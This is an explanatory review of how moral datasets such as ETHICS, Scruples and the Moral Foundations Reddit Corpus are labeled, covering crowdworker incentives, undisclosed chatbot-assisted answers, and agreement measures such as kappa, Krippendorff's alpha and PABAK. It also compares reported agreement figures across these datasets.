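# Annotator Reliability, Inattention and AI-Assisted Labeling in Moral Datasets

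## How moral datasets get their labels

A moral dataset is a collection of short texts and people's moral judgments about them, such as that an action was wrong or that a comment appeals to loyalty. Researchers use these datasets to train AI systems to give the judgments people gave, and to test the systems by counting how often their answers match the human ones. Each thing people judge is an *item*, a person who judges it is an *annotator*, and the judgment that ends up in the dataset is the item's *label*.

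Both uses assume that a label records what somebody thought after reading and considering the item. The finished file doesn't guarantee this, since each label appears there only as a word or a number. A label's usefulness depends on how it was produced.

### From a scenario to a label

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes how ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples, was made. One part of it covers everyday right and wrong, and its short scenarios came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. After passing a qualification test, a worker wrote a scenario in which a first-person narrator does something clearly wrong, and a similarly worded one in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong. The similar wording matters because a small change of fact can reverse a moral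 judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people usually accept taking a penny lying on the street, but not taking cash from a wallet lying there.

Suppose a worker submits the wallet version, and five other workers each mark it wrong or not wrong. The researchers keep the item if at least four of the five agree and discard it if they split three to two. If the item is kept, it carries a single *aggregated label*, "wrong", in place of the five answers. Researchers usually aggregate by simple majority vote, and the four-of-five rule is stricter.

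When five workers split four to one, the label records only the majority answer, and when they split three to two, the item is discarded. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this because they wanted clear-cut cases. For the same reason, they steered workers away from divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and they count "I broke into a building" as wrong even though a firefighter might have an excellent reason to do it. The remaining labels record judgments on which English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain mostly agree.

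The researchers then trained existing language models further on the labeled scenarios, tested them on scenarios they had held back, and counted how often the predictions matched the labels. RoBERTa-large, one of the stronger models of 2020, matched the label on 90.4% of the ordinary test items for everyday morality, where guessing would give 50%. It matched 63.4% on a "hard" test set, which the researchers had built from the items on which two smaller models did worst. This method finds difficult items, but it will tend to find mislabeled ones too, because a model that has learned the general pattern will miss an item whose label doesn't fit it. Nobody can tell from the score alone which misses come from difficult items and which come from wrong labels.

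### Four kinds of task

The wallet item asks for a *verdict*: is this wrong? Verdicts need not come from paid workers. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected some 32,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters vote that the author is at fault, or the other party, or everybody, or nobody, or that they need more information. One author had shut the door on a salesperson before he could begin his pitch; seven commenters voted, and all seven blamed the salesperson. Lourie and colleagues kept the vote counts for every story, so a reader can see where the forum split. Hendrycks and colleagues drew on the same forum for their longer scenarios and did nearly the opposite, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes of which 95% or more went the same way. (They set aside about a thousand contested posts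 as a separate test of whether models can detect disagreement.)

In a *coding* task, annotators decide which moral values a text expresses, whether or not they share those values. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) presents 16,123 Reddit comments that people coded this way. If a fan swears to stand by a team whether it wins or loses, a coder should mark the comment as loyalty, even if the comment doesn't use the word and the coder finds sport tedious.

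The categories in such corpora often come from moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others. According to the theory, moral judgment comes from several sets of intuitions, each of which helped humans solve a different problem of living together. The original five are care (avoiding harm to others), fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority (deference to legitimate leaders and respect for tradition) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination). A 2023 revision split fairness into equality (people ending up with similar outcomes) and proportionality (people getting what their effort or merit has earned).

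Trager and colleagues use the resulting six categories, plus one for comments that call something right or wrong without appealing to any of the six. The text of a comment often doesn't settle which category applies. Their coding manual gives the example of a writer who finds everything going on with abortion these days reprehensible. The remark is probably about equality if the writer is a civil rights campaigner, but more likely about purity if the writer is a conservative Christian. Coders see only the remark, so they also record how confident they are in their coding.

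A third format is the *choice* between two options. Lourie and colleagues took short descriptions of actions from their forum stories, paired them at random, and asked five Mechanical Turk workers per pair which action was less ethical. One pair consisted of telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers chose the library action as less ethical. Annotators have to choose even if they see nothing wrong with either action, so their choices don't show whether they considered either one wrong.

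Finally, annotators can write *free-text moral rules*. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang et al., 2020) showed workers a one-sentence situation and asked for one to five rules of thumb, each a judgment about an action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". A rule had to make sense without the situation and apply beyond it. For a customer who did not tip a cashier last Tuesday, a rule that mentions last Tuesday is too narrow and "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague; the guidelines recommend something in between, about tipping cashiers in shops. One situation can prompt competing rules. About punching a friend who stole from the narrator, an annotator can write both that injuring people is unacceptable and that it is OK to want revenge, and the dataset includes both rules without a vote to choose between them.

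Forbes and colleagues then had other workers label each rule's attributes and asked them to put their own opinions aside. The workers recorded how good or bad the action is according to the rule as written, then estimated what portion of people would agree. So some labels in moral datasets record what the annotator believes other people think. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applies the rule format to chatbots, with three annotators each writing a rule that bears on a chatbot's reply. When a chatbot claims to smoke marijuana to relax, one rule may be that breaking the law is wrong and another that trying recreational drugs is okay. The rules are also sorted by moral foundation, but using the original five foundations plus liberty.

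Later projects also reuse these labels. Ziems and colleagues note that Delphi, an AI system that gives moral judgments on everyday situations, learned from the work of Forbes and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Lourie and colleagues, among other sources. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, its makers reversed the labels on the paired actions so that the system would learn to pick the more acceptable one. The workers had picked the less acceptable action, which in a forced choice is nearly the same judgment. If a worker answered the pair about the library and the parsley carelessly, that answer also became part of Delphi's training data.

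### Trained coders and crowdworkers

Trager and colleagues began with 27 undergraduate research assistants, who spent two months on lectures, readings, discussions and practice rounds. The researchers then picked five, partly for commitment and partly for how well their labels agreed with other people's, and these five did most of the labeling. Projects with trained coders usually follow this pattern, with a few people, long preparation and a written manual. Coders who practice until they agree may suppress their own reading to match everyone else's. Trager and colleagues recognized this risk, so they asked for consistency but warned against stereotyped answers that would raise agreement without reflecting the coder's own beliefs.

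A *crowdworker* earns money by the task, through a platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. The research team, which Mechanical Turk calls the requester, posts a batch of tasks and sets a price for each. On Mechanical Turk, the requester approves or rejects each answer the worker submits, and pays only for approved ones. Because pay is per task, someone who answers in half the time earns twice as much per hour.

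Requesters use the threat of rejection to limit this, but on moral items they have no correct answer to compare with, so they tend to check whether a worker agrees with the others. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research on managers who treated every low-agreement answer as a mistake and refused to pay large numbers of workers, when widespread disagreement more likely meant that the task was unclear. On moral items, the same policy would give workers with unusual opinions a reason not to report them.

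Crowdworkers and trained coders do differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Forbes and colleagues paid crowdworkers to take a qualification with a quiz on each guideline, then moved those who passed to a staging pool where the researchers read every rule they wrote. Ziems and colleagues required at least six correct answers out of seven before a similar trial period. Both groups also do a lot of repetitive work. The 137 crowdworkers of Forbes and colleagues wrote 292,000 rules, an average of more than 2,000 each, not counting the attribute labels. If five coders label 16,123 comments, with at least three coders per comment, each must label more than 9,000 on average, and two months of training does not make that work interesting.

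Both groups of annotators were unrepresentative of humanity. Trager and colleagues used student coders at a private American university, who were more liberal and came from richer families than the average American. A quarter of the crowdworkers Ziems and colleagues recruited leaned conservative.

### Reliability and validity

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that labeling is a kind of measurement, and that people should judge it by its reliability and validity, as they would any instrument. A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it would give the same result. For labels, that can mean that other annotators would give the same answer (*inter-annotator agreement*) or that the same annotator would give it on another day (*response stability*). A measurement is *valid* if it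 captures what it is meant to capture.

Most teams check only whether annotators agree, because agreement is easy to compute and doesn't require a correct answer. But if the instructions ask whether an act is wrong and all five workers take this to mean illegal, they will agree about crossing an empty road against the light. Their labels will then reliably measure what people believe about the law rather than whether they think the act is immoral. More generally, Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can all misread a concept, share a mistaken assumption, or interpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

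Pursuing agreement can even reduce validity. One of their interviewees had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Speakers kept interrupting one another, which made sentence-by-sentence coding difficult, so the team switched to coding longer stretches of text to raise agreement. A claim about a woman made three times in one exchange then counted only once, even though, as the interviewee said, repetition affects listeners.

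An agreement filter also does not prove that anybody read the item. If five workers each labeled items by tossing a coin, at least four would agree in 12 of the 32 possible outcomes, so the four-of-five rule would keep about 38% of the items.

If a population is divided over the morality of an act, a valid measurement should show that division, so disagreement among annotators doesn't necessarily mean the labels are invalid. In that case, near-perfect agreement among five annotators would be a reason to ask who they were and how the researchers asked the question.

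### Three ways a label can fail

If the vote on the wallet was four to one, the worker who marked it "not wrong" may have meant it. Perhaps she thinks that cash on a public street belongs to whoever finds it. Her label would then be a considered human judgment that the other four workers don't share.

The annotator may also have skimmed the sentence, noticed "lying on the street", and clicked an answer without paying attention to the rest. Survey researchers call this *satisficing*, or giving answers that are just good enough to get by. Or she may have pasted the scenario into ChatGPT and copied its verdict, in which case the dataset contains an *undisclosed model answer*.

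The entry in the file is identical in all three cases because it records a *bounded response*, an answer that the annotator picks from a fixed set such as yes or no. A click leaves almost nothing to examine, unlike a free-text rule, which has at least some wording. The four workers in the majority may also have skimmed or pasted, but nobody has a reason to check because their answers agree.

Harvey and colleagues classify annotation problems by source in a similar way. Their "subjectivity" covers answers that depend on the annotator's values, "error" covers failures to follow instructions, and "identity" covers problems with who answered, such as an AI system responding to a task meant to elicit human preferences. They add two sources outside the annotator: instructions that leave the answer open, and items that lack the information needed to answer, as the abortion remark arguably does.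 Problems from either of these sources can be mistaken for a difference in values.

Harvey and colleagues sort by source because the remedies differ. A team can retrain an annotator who makes errors, and it can remove machine-generated answers if it can find them. For subjectivity, they suggest better instructions and a refined set of categories, which suit coding tasks better than moral verdicts. A manual can define loyalty for a coder, but instructions on what to find wrong would replace the judgment that the researchers set out to collect.

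AI-assisted labeling is the newest of these problems. It hardly affects the labels from Forbes and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Lourie and colleagues, who all published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. It is a concern for data collected since. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten people at the end of 2025, and two of them described trouble keeping crowdworkers from using language models.

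## How agreement between annotators is measured

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is *percent agreement*, the percentage of items to which two annotators gave the same label. If two people label 100 comments and match on 90, their agreement is 90%.

The percentage of items on which annotators agree is hard to compare between studies because some agreement happens by chance, and the amount varies. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two causes. The first is the number of categories. Two annotators who pick labels at random will agree, on average, on half the items if there are two labels, but on only a third if there are three. The second is how evenly the labels occur. If two annotators each label a random 95% of comments "not moral", they will agree on an average of 90.5% of all comments.

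In an example from *Reliability and measurement error*, two radiologists read the same 200 X-rays. Each calls five of them abnormal, but they never pick the same one. They still agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%, because both call those 190 normal.

### Correcting for chance

Several coefficients correct for this using the same formula:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement annotators achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators matched as often as chance predicts. A negative score means they matched less often than that, as the radiologists did, with a score slightly below zero.

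Calculating Ae requires a model of how annotators would answer by chance, and the coefficients differ mainly in that model.

*Cohen's kappa*, from 1960, is for two annotators who both label every item. It calculates chance agreement, Ae, from each annotator's own label rates. If one marks a category on a proportion p of items and the other on a proportion q, then by chance they both mark it on pq of the items and both leave it unmarked on (1 − p)(1 − q). Ae is the sum of these two proportions.

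*Fleiss' kappa*, from 1971, works for any number of annotators. The observed agreement on an item is the share of annotator pairs that match. Five annotators form ten pairs, so a four-to-one split gives 0.6 (six matching pairs) and a three-to-two split gives 0.4. Ao is the average over all items. To get Ae, researchers pool everybody's answers, square the proportion that went to each label, and add the squares. The result depends on how many votes each label got but doesn't depend on who cast them, so the measure suits crowdwork, where different people answer different items, provided that every item gets the same number of answers.

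Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the label rates, rather than Cohen's kappa. The difference matters when annotators have different standards. If a strict annotator marks 15 of 100 comments as being about purity, and a lenient one marks only five of those 15, they agree on 90 comments. Cohen's kappa is 0.46 and the pooled version is 0.44, because Cohen's method treats part of the difference in strictness as expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling for estimating how well new annotators would reproduce the labels, since new annotators will also differ in strictness. They add that the gap is usually small and shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

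*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between two answers to the same item, and De is the average distance between two answers drawn from the whole dataset, whichever items they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if two labels are the same and 1 if they differ, and alpha then nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. For a rating of how wrong an action is, from 1 to 5, the usual choice is the squared difference. A 1 against a 2 then counts as 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. With either kappa in its basic form, both pairs would count as equally bad disagreements. (A weighted version of Cohen's kappa fixes this for two annotators.)

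Alpha also allows for missing answers, which are common when a project divides the work among annotators. In the Reddit corpus from Trager and colleagues, some comments have labels from three coders, some from four and a few from all five. But alpha depends on the distance chosen, and on moral scales the right distance is often unclear. For example, nobody knows whether the step from "acceptable" to "bad" is as large as the step from "bad" to "very bad".

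The *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa*, or PABAK, is the simplest to compute. For yes-or-no labels it is

PABAK = 2Ao − 1

which is what the general formula gives if Ae is always one half. *Kappa Variations*, a set of online statistics notes, traces the adjustment to Byrt, Bishop and Carlin in 1993. "Prevalence" is how common the category is. "Bias" here means only that one annotator uses the category more often than the other, and has nothing to do with prejudice.

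| Coefficient | Basis for chance agreement | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None | A first look at any two annotators |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own label rates | Two annotators who both label every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Everybody's label rates, pooled | Many annotators, equal numbers per item, unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All answers pooled, with a chosen distance | Many annotators, missing answers, ordered or numerical scales |
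| PABAK | Every label equally likely | Yes-or-no labels with very uneven rates (disputed) |

These agreement measures are meaningful only if the annotators worked separately. According to Artstein and Poesio, Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, recommends using at least three annotators, finalizing the written instructions in advance, and not letting annotators discuss their answers. Annotators who settle a case together will agree on it, but this doesn't show that two other people with the same instructions would. Trager and colleagues resolved early disagreements by discussion, which sometimes changed labels, though their annotators later labeled comments independently.

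### A worked example

Suppose two annotators read 100 texts and mark each one that expresses purity. Each marks ten texts, and five of these are the same. The first annotator alone marks five texts, the second alone marks another five, and neither marks the remaining 85. The annotators therefore agree on 5 + 85 = 90 texts.

Two annotators who each mark 10% of the texts would both mark 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them by chance and both leave 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% unmarked, so expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 90% of the texts, Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44 and PABAK is 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80.

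Now suppose purity is common. Each annotator marks 50 texts and they coincide on 45, so they still disagree on ten.

| | Purity marked on 10% of texts | Purity marked on 50% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it | 5 | 45 |
| Only one marks it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither marks it | 85 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |

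Both columns have the same ten disagreements, but in the first the annotators agree that purity is present in only five texts. When one annotator marks a text as purity, the chance that the other did too is 50% in the first column and 90% in the second. Artstein and Poesio show that when a category is rare, kappa is approximately this proportion. A kappa of 0.44 therefore indicates roughly how far to trust a "purity" label, but almost nothing about the "no purity" labels, which are nearly all uncontested.

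Moral categories are often this rare or rarer. By majority vote, purity appears in 323 of the 16,123 comments in the Reddit corpus, or 2%. In *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (Lin, Hoover and colleagues, 2017), three trained coders labeled 4,191 tweets about Hurricane Sandy, and purity appears in 159 of them.

### Should researchers adjust for rarity?

Trager and colleagues report both Fleiss' kappa and PABAK. Most of the kappas are low, while the PABAK values are medium to high. They adjust for prevalence because it heavily influences kappa and moral language is rare. Lin and colleagues report only PABAK. Both teams cite Sim and Wright's *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005), a guide for musculoskeletal research that lists prevalence among the factors that can influence the size of kappa.

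The case for adjusting is that equally careful annotators can get very different kappas. If two annotators each misjudge a random 5% of texts, whether or not purity is present, they will agree on 90.5% of texts however common purity is, so PABAK is always 0.81. Kappa is 0.81 if purity is present in half the texts, 0.61 if it is in a tenth, and 0.25 if it is in 2%. Someone who compared the kappas for care and purity might conclude that the annotators understood care better, when the only difference was that care appeared in more texts.

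The choice of texts for a corpus also affects prevalence. Trager and colleagues found too little moral language in a random sample, so they scored comments by how close their wording was to lists of moral words and drew half of the corpus from the top-scoring 5%. A random sample of Reddit comments would probably have given lower kappas, even with the same coders and manual.

Kappa estimates are also typically imprecise when some categories are much rarer than others, as Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*. The standard-error formula in *Kappa Variations* gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.77 for the kappa of 0.44 on 100 texts, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 for the kappa of 0.80 in the balanced case.

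The argument against PABAK is that it brings back the problem that chance correction was meant to remove. On yes-or-no items, it is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information. It assumes that an annotator working by chance would mark purity on half of all texts, which nobody would do. If two annotators each mark a random 4% of texts without reading them, they agree on about 92% of texts and PABAK is 0.85. Kappa is 0, which is correct because they agree no more often than chance predicts.

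Artstein and Poesio accept that labels can be mostly correct while kappa is low. They still defend kappa because a reliable annotator has to be able to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, annotators can agree often without doing so. They also see a problem with treating all labels as equally likely when there are more than two, because a researcher could raise the score by adding categories that no one uses. With 90% agreement, the score is 0.80 for two categories and 0.89 for ten.

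When purity is present in 2% of texts, the annotators who err 5% of the time each mark most of those texts correctly, but they also mistakenly mark 5% of the far larger remainder. Only about 28% of the texts that one of them marks really express purity. The two sides disagree about whether to measure the annotators' care, which is high and reflected in PABAK, or the quality of the purity labels, which is poor and reflected in kappa. Kappa is more relevant to people who use a moral dataset, because they rely on the labels. A low kappa doesn't prove that the annotators were careless, but readers can't tell from PABAK alone how good the rare labels are. If papers published how many texts were marked by both annotators, by only one and by neither, readers could compute whichever coefficient they want.

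A larger sample reduces the imprecision but does not resolve the rest of the dispute. Krippendorff recommends enough items to yield at least five chance agreements on each category. If each annotator marks purity on 10% of texts, two annotators will both mark it by chance on an average of one text in 100, so the sample needs 500 texts. If each marks it on 2%, the sample needs 12,500.

### How much several annotators help

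The coefficients so far describe single answers. An aggregated label is more reliable than a single answer because individual slips partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to predict how lengthening a test improves it, gives the size of the gain:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater, k is the number of raters, and R is the reliability of their average. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items. If r is 0.3, then 30% of the variation comes from the items and 70% is error. Averaging three raters' ratings leaves the item variation at 0.3 but cuts the error to 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23, so the reliability is 0.3 / 0.53 = 0.56. Five raters give 0.68 and ten give 0.81. Going from ten to twenty adds less than 0.1.

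A dataset can therefore have dependable combined labels even if any two annotators often disagree. An R of 0.81 means that the average of these ten raters should correlate at 0.81 with the average of another ten recruited in the same way, not that the raters agree with each other. If half the population thinks an action is wrong, a large enough group of raters will reliably produce an average near the middle. Although that average will measure public opinion well, it will be a poor guide to what any one person thinks. The formula applies to averages of numerical ratings and is only a rough guide for majority votes on yes-or-no items.

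The calculation depends on raters having independent errors, which is a strong assumption for moral items. Suppose that only 20% of the variation in ratings comes from how wrong the actions are, and another 10% comes from a shortcut that all the raters use, such as rating anything with a swear word as worse. The remaining 70% is individual error. Any two raters will still correlate at 0.3, and the formula will still give 0.81 for ten raters. But averaging reduces only the individual error. With ten raters, the part that tracks wrongness makes up 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.07), or 54%, of the variation in the averages. Adding more raters cannot raise this share above 67%, because they all use the shortcut.

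### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word, usually from a scale that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977: 0 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* also presents a 1991 version by Douglas Altman, which replaces "substantial" with "good" and "slight" with "poor". It cautions that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

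Other fields use stricter standards. In content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, researchers adopted a rule from Krippendorff's 1980 book that agreement of 0.8 is good and 0.67 to 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff was very cautious about the 0.67 threshold and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". They describe choosing an adequate level for a given purpose as "little more than a black art".

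The kappa of 0.44 from the worked example is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, but too low for even tentative conclusions in content analysis. With PABAK, the same answers show "substantial" agreement. The annotators who marked 4% of texts at random had a PABAK of 0.85, which would count as "almost perfect" agreement. Landis and Koch proposed these labels for kappa, and there is no reason to expect them to fit a coefficient that behaves so differently on rare categories. Lin and colleagues still apply them to their PABAK scores, which range from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Without the kappas or the underlying counts, a reader can't tell what those labels mean for purity.

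Reporting that agreement is significantly better than chance is not enough because, as Cohen pointed out, researchers normally expect far more than that from a measurement. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows how low the true agreement could plausibly be.

A fixed agreement threshold makes most sense when items have right answers and disagreement is error. Artstein and Poesio cite projects that reached 0.8 or more when coders labeled what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking a question or giving an instruction. When people hold different moral views, a team can reach 0.8 by dropping contested items or hiring similar annotators, but neither makes the labels more accurate. Teams still feel pressure to reach high agreement, and several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that outsiders often would not accept their annotations without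 it. These researchers also had a wide choice of coefficients. An earlier review had counted 22, many of them mathematically equivalent.

### What no coefficient can show

Agreement coefficients are calculated only from the labels, so they cannot show how the annotators chose them. In the worked example, the two annotators both marked five texts as purity, and kappa is 0.44 whatever their reasons. They may have read all five and recognized that the writers were talking about contamination or the sacred. They may share a bias, for example because both associate purity with religious conservatives and overlook it when an environmentalist calls a river defiled. Or both may have marked any text that contained the word "disgusting".

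Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had seen annotators judge a text's sentiment by its keywords instead of reading it carefully. This shortcut would be hard to spot in a corpus whose makers used lists of moral words to find half of the texts, because the keyword would often point to the right answer. Workers who paste items into the same chatbot will also agree, because their answers come from the same source.

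Agreement coefficients don't distinguish random disagreements from systematic ones. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which these coefficients poorly predicted how well a model could learn from the labels. A model trained on enough examples can still learn the general pattern when annotators make random mistakes. But it may also learn an individual annotator's bias, such as consistently treating swearing as a violation of purity, even though kappa could be as high as it is with random mistakes, or higher.

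In a separate chapter, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore such patterns, because a single overall coefficient can hide differences between annotators and between items. A team could compute agreement for each pair of annotators and find that one annotator disagrees with all the others about texts that contain swear words. But if all the annotators treat swearing as impure, every pair will agree on those texts and the breakdown will show no problem.

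## How much annotators agree on moral items

Most published agreement coefficients for moral items are below 0.67, the minimum content analysts require for tentative conclusions. The main exceptions come from datasets whose creators asked for clear-cut items.

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (Hoover et al., 2020) contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Twenty-three trained annotators recorded which of the original five moral foundations each tweet expressed, and whether it expressed the virtue or the matching vice, such as loyalty or betrayal. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each foundation and described the agreement as low to moderate.

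Other researchers have published agreement figures for different kinds of material. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) collected judgments of YouTube comments about "canceling", in which crowds of users try to shame a celebrity out of public life. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) asked people which moral foundations they saw in 200 images, to check a classifier's labels. In *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) used the ETHICS method to build a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples.

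| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | Code moral foundations in tweets | 23 trained; usually 3 or 4 per tweet | Alpha low to moderate |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | Code moral values in 16,123 comments | 5 trained, chosen from 27; at least 3 per comment | Fleiss' kappa mostly low; PABAK medium to high |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Rate rules about chatbot replies | 186 crowdworkers; 3 ratings per rule | Intraclass correlation 0.42 to 0.72 |
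| ETHICS | Judge actions, duties, traits, fairness and pleasantness | Crowdworkers; 3, 5 or 7 per item | No coefficient; a rule for keeping items |
| JETHICS | The same kinds of judgment, in Japanese | Crowdworkers; 3 or 4 per item | Kappa 0.61 on average; 0.18 to 0.78 by part |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Write moral rules and label their attributes | 137 crowdworkers | 50 people's labels for each of 400 rules |
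| Scruples | Give verdicts on stories; pick the less ethical of two actions | Reddit voters; 5 crowdworkers per pair | Vote counts and an estimated ceiling |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | 1.7 million judgments from older datasets | The crowdworkers of those datasets | Labels taken over unchanged |
| Canceling corpus | Label the stance and acceptability of 2,094 comments | 57 activists, researchers and students; about 6 per comment | Alpha 0.50 for stance, 0.22 for acceptability |
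| MoralCLIP human labels | Find moral foundations in 200 images | 12 people; 3 per image | Alpha 0.18 to 0.42 by foundation |

Hendrycks and colleagues publish no kappa or alpha for ETHICS, only the rule they used to decide which items to keep. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, takes every example from existing datasets and keeps the crowdworkers' judgments unchanged, so there were no new answers to compare. The Norm Bank therefore mixes ETHICS items that were filtered for consensus with Social Chemistry rules that were not.

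An agreement coefficient makes sense only for the attribute labels in Social Chemistry 101. Two workers who write different rules about the same situation haven't disagreed in the sense that kappa measures, and Forbes and colleagues wanted rules from varying perspectives. They collected labels from 50 people for each of 400 rules, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses this subset to study how language models perceive norms.

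The intraclass correlation in the Moral Integrity Corpus measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the items. Researchers can report it for a single rater or for the average of several, and the average gives a higher number, so it shouldn't be read as an alpha. Ziems and colleagues found a lower alpha for two of their rating scales.

### Do some foundations get more agreement than others?

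In the Twitter corpus, authority, loyalty and purity had the lowest alphas, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that people read these foundations more subjectively. Annotators also chose these foundations least often, marking purity in 9% of their answers and loyalty and authority in about 14% each, compared with 19% for fairness and 20% for care. Rare categories tend to get lower coefficients even when annotators are equally careful, so the alphas don't show how much of the difference is due to subjectivity.

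The foundations rank differently for the images. Alpha was 0.42 for care, 0.40 for purity, 0.29 for loyalty, 0.22 for authority and 0.18 for fairness. Condez and colleagues suggest that care is a nearly universal concern, while ideas of fairness and authority vary more between cultures. But their annotators reached a consensus about fairness on 94.6% of the images, a higher share than for any other foundation. Very high consensus with a low alpha would be expected if fairness rarely appeared in the images. The estimates are also imprecise, with margins of ±0.145 for fairness and ±0.19 for purity. Care had comparatively high agreement in both datasets, but purity was near the top in one and near the bottom in the other, so it is too early to rank the foundations by agreement.

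### Describing a text and judging it

Lo and colleagues offer a better comparison, because the same people answered two questions about the same comments. For each of six celebrities, the annotators read a summary of the controversy, watched a short news report and labeled 35 comments. They first recorded whether the comment's writer meant to attack the celebrity, defend them or do neither (the comment's *stance*). Then they rated how acceptable they found the comment, from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). Alpha was 0.50 for stance and 0.22 for acceptability.

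The comments about the author J. K. Rowling show why the answers can differ. Most of them defended her against criticism of her remarks about transgender people, but many did so by attacking actors who had spoken out against her. Two annotators can agree that such a comment defends Rowling and still disagree about whether it's acceptable. Lo and colleagues conclude that people agree more about what a writer intended than about which messages are unacceptable.

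Some of the gap may come from the answer format. Stance had three options, while acceptability had a four-point scale, on which two people who feel the same about a comment may choose 2 and 3. Ziems and colleagues give this as the likely reason for their lower alphas on ratings of how bad it is to break a rule and how many people would agree with the rule. A yes-or-no question about acceptability would have made the comparison with stance cleaner, but it probably wouldn't have eliminated a gap this large.

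Annotators' values can affect descriptions too. Lo and colleagues used a moral foundations questionnaire to sort their annotators into two groups. The group that cared more about loyalty, authority and purity labeled 21% of the Rowling comments as attacks on her, compared with 13% for the other group.

Annotators can also disagree about matters of fact. In the Moral Integrity Corpus, they estimated what percentage of people worldwide would agree with a rule, a question that has a true answer even if nobody knows it. Ziems and colleagues report that human answers to this question had a correlation of only 0.17 with the dataset's labels, compared with 0.30 for how severe it is to break the rule. The correlation is low partly because annotators rarely wrote rules that they thought most people would reject, so the labels varied little.

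### How design affects the figure

The kappa for everyday morality in JETHICS is 0.74, far above the 0.22 for acceptability in the canceling corpus, although annotators judged what is acceptable in both. Differences between the items probably explain much of the gap. Lo and colleagues sampled comments that strangers had posted in the middle of an argument, while Takeshita and Rzepka had crowdworkers write examples together with a label, such as "Throwing a stone into a donation box". The part of JETHICS about the duties of a role, which includes an item where an exam invigilator concludes that he should sing during the exam, has an even higher kappa of 0.78.

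The checking procedure may also have raised agreement in JETHICS. Workers saw an example with its proposed label and decided whether the two fit, whereas Lo and colleagues' annotators had no suggested answer. A suggested answer can sway unsure annotators toward the same label.

Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. The utilitarian part of JETHICS has a kappa of only 0.18. Each item pairs two similar situations, such as dry air that dries a futon faster and dry air that makes someone thirsty, and the label marks which brings more happiness. Takeshita and Rzepka think agreement was low because workers relied on their personal ideas of well-being. For the corresponding part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to rank situations as a typical person from the United States would. That instruction should raise agreement, since workers with different tastes may still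 share a stereotype of a typical American. It also means the labels reflect what workers believe other people would prefer rather than what they would prefer themselves.

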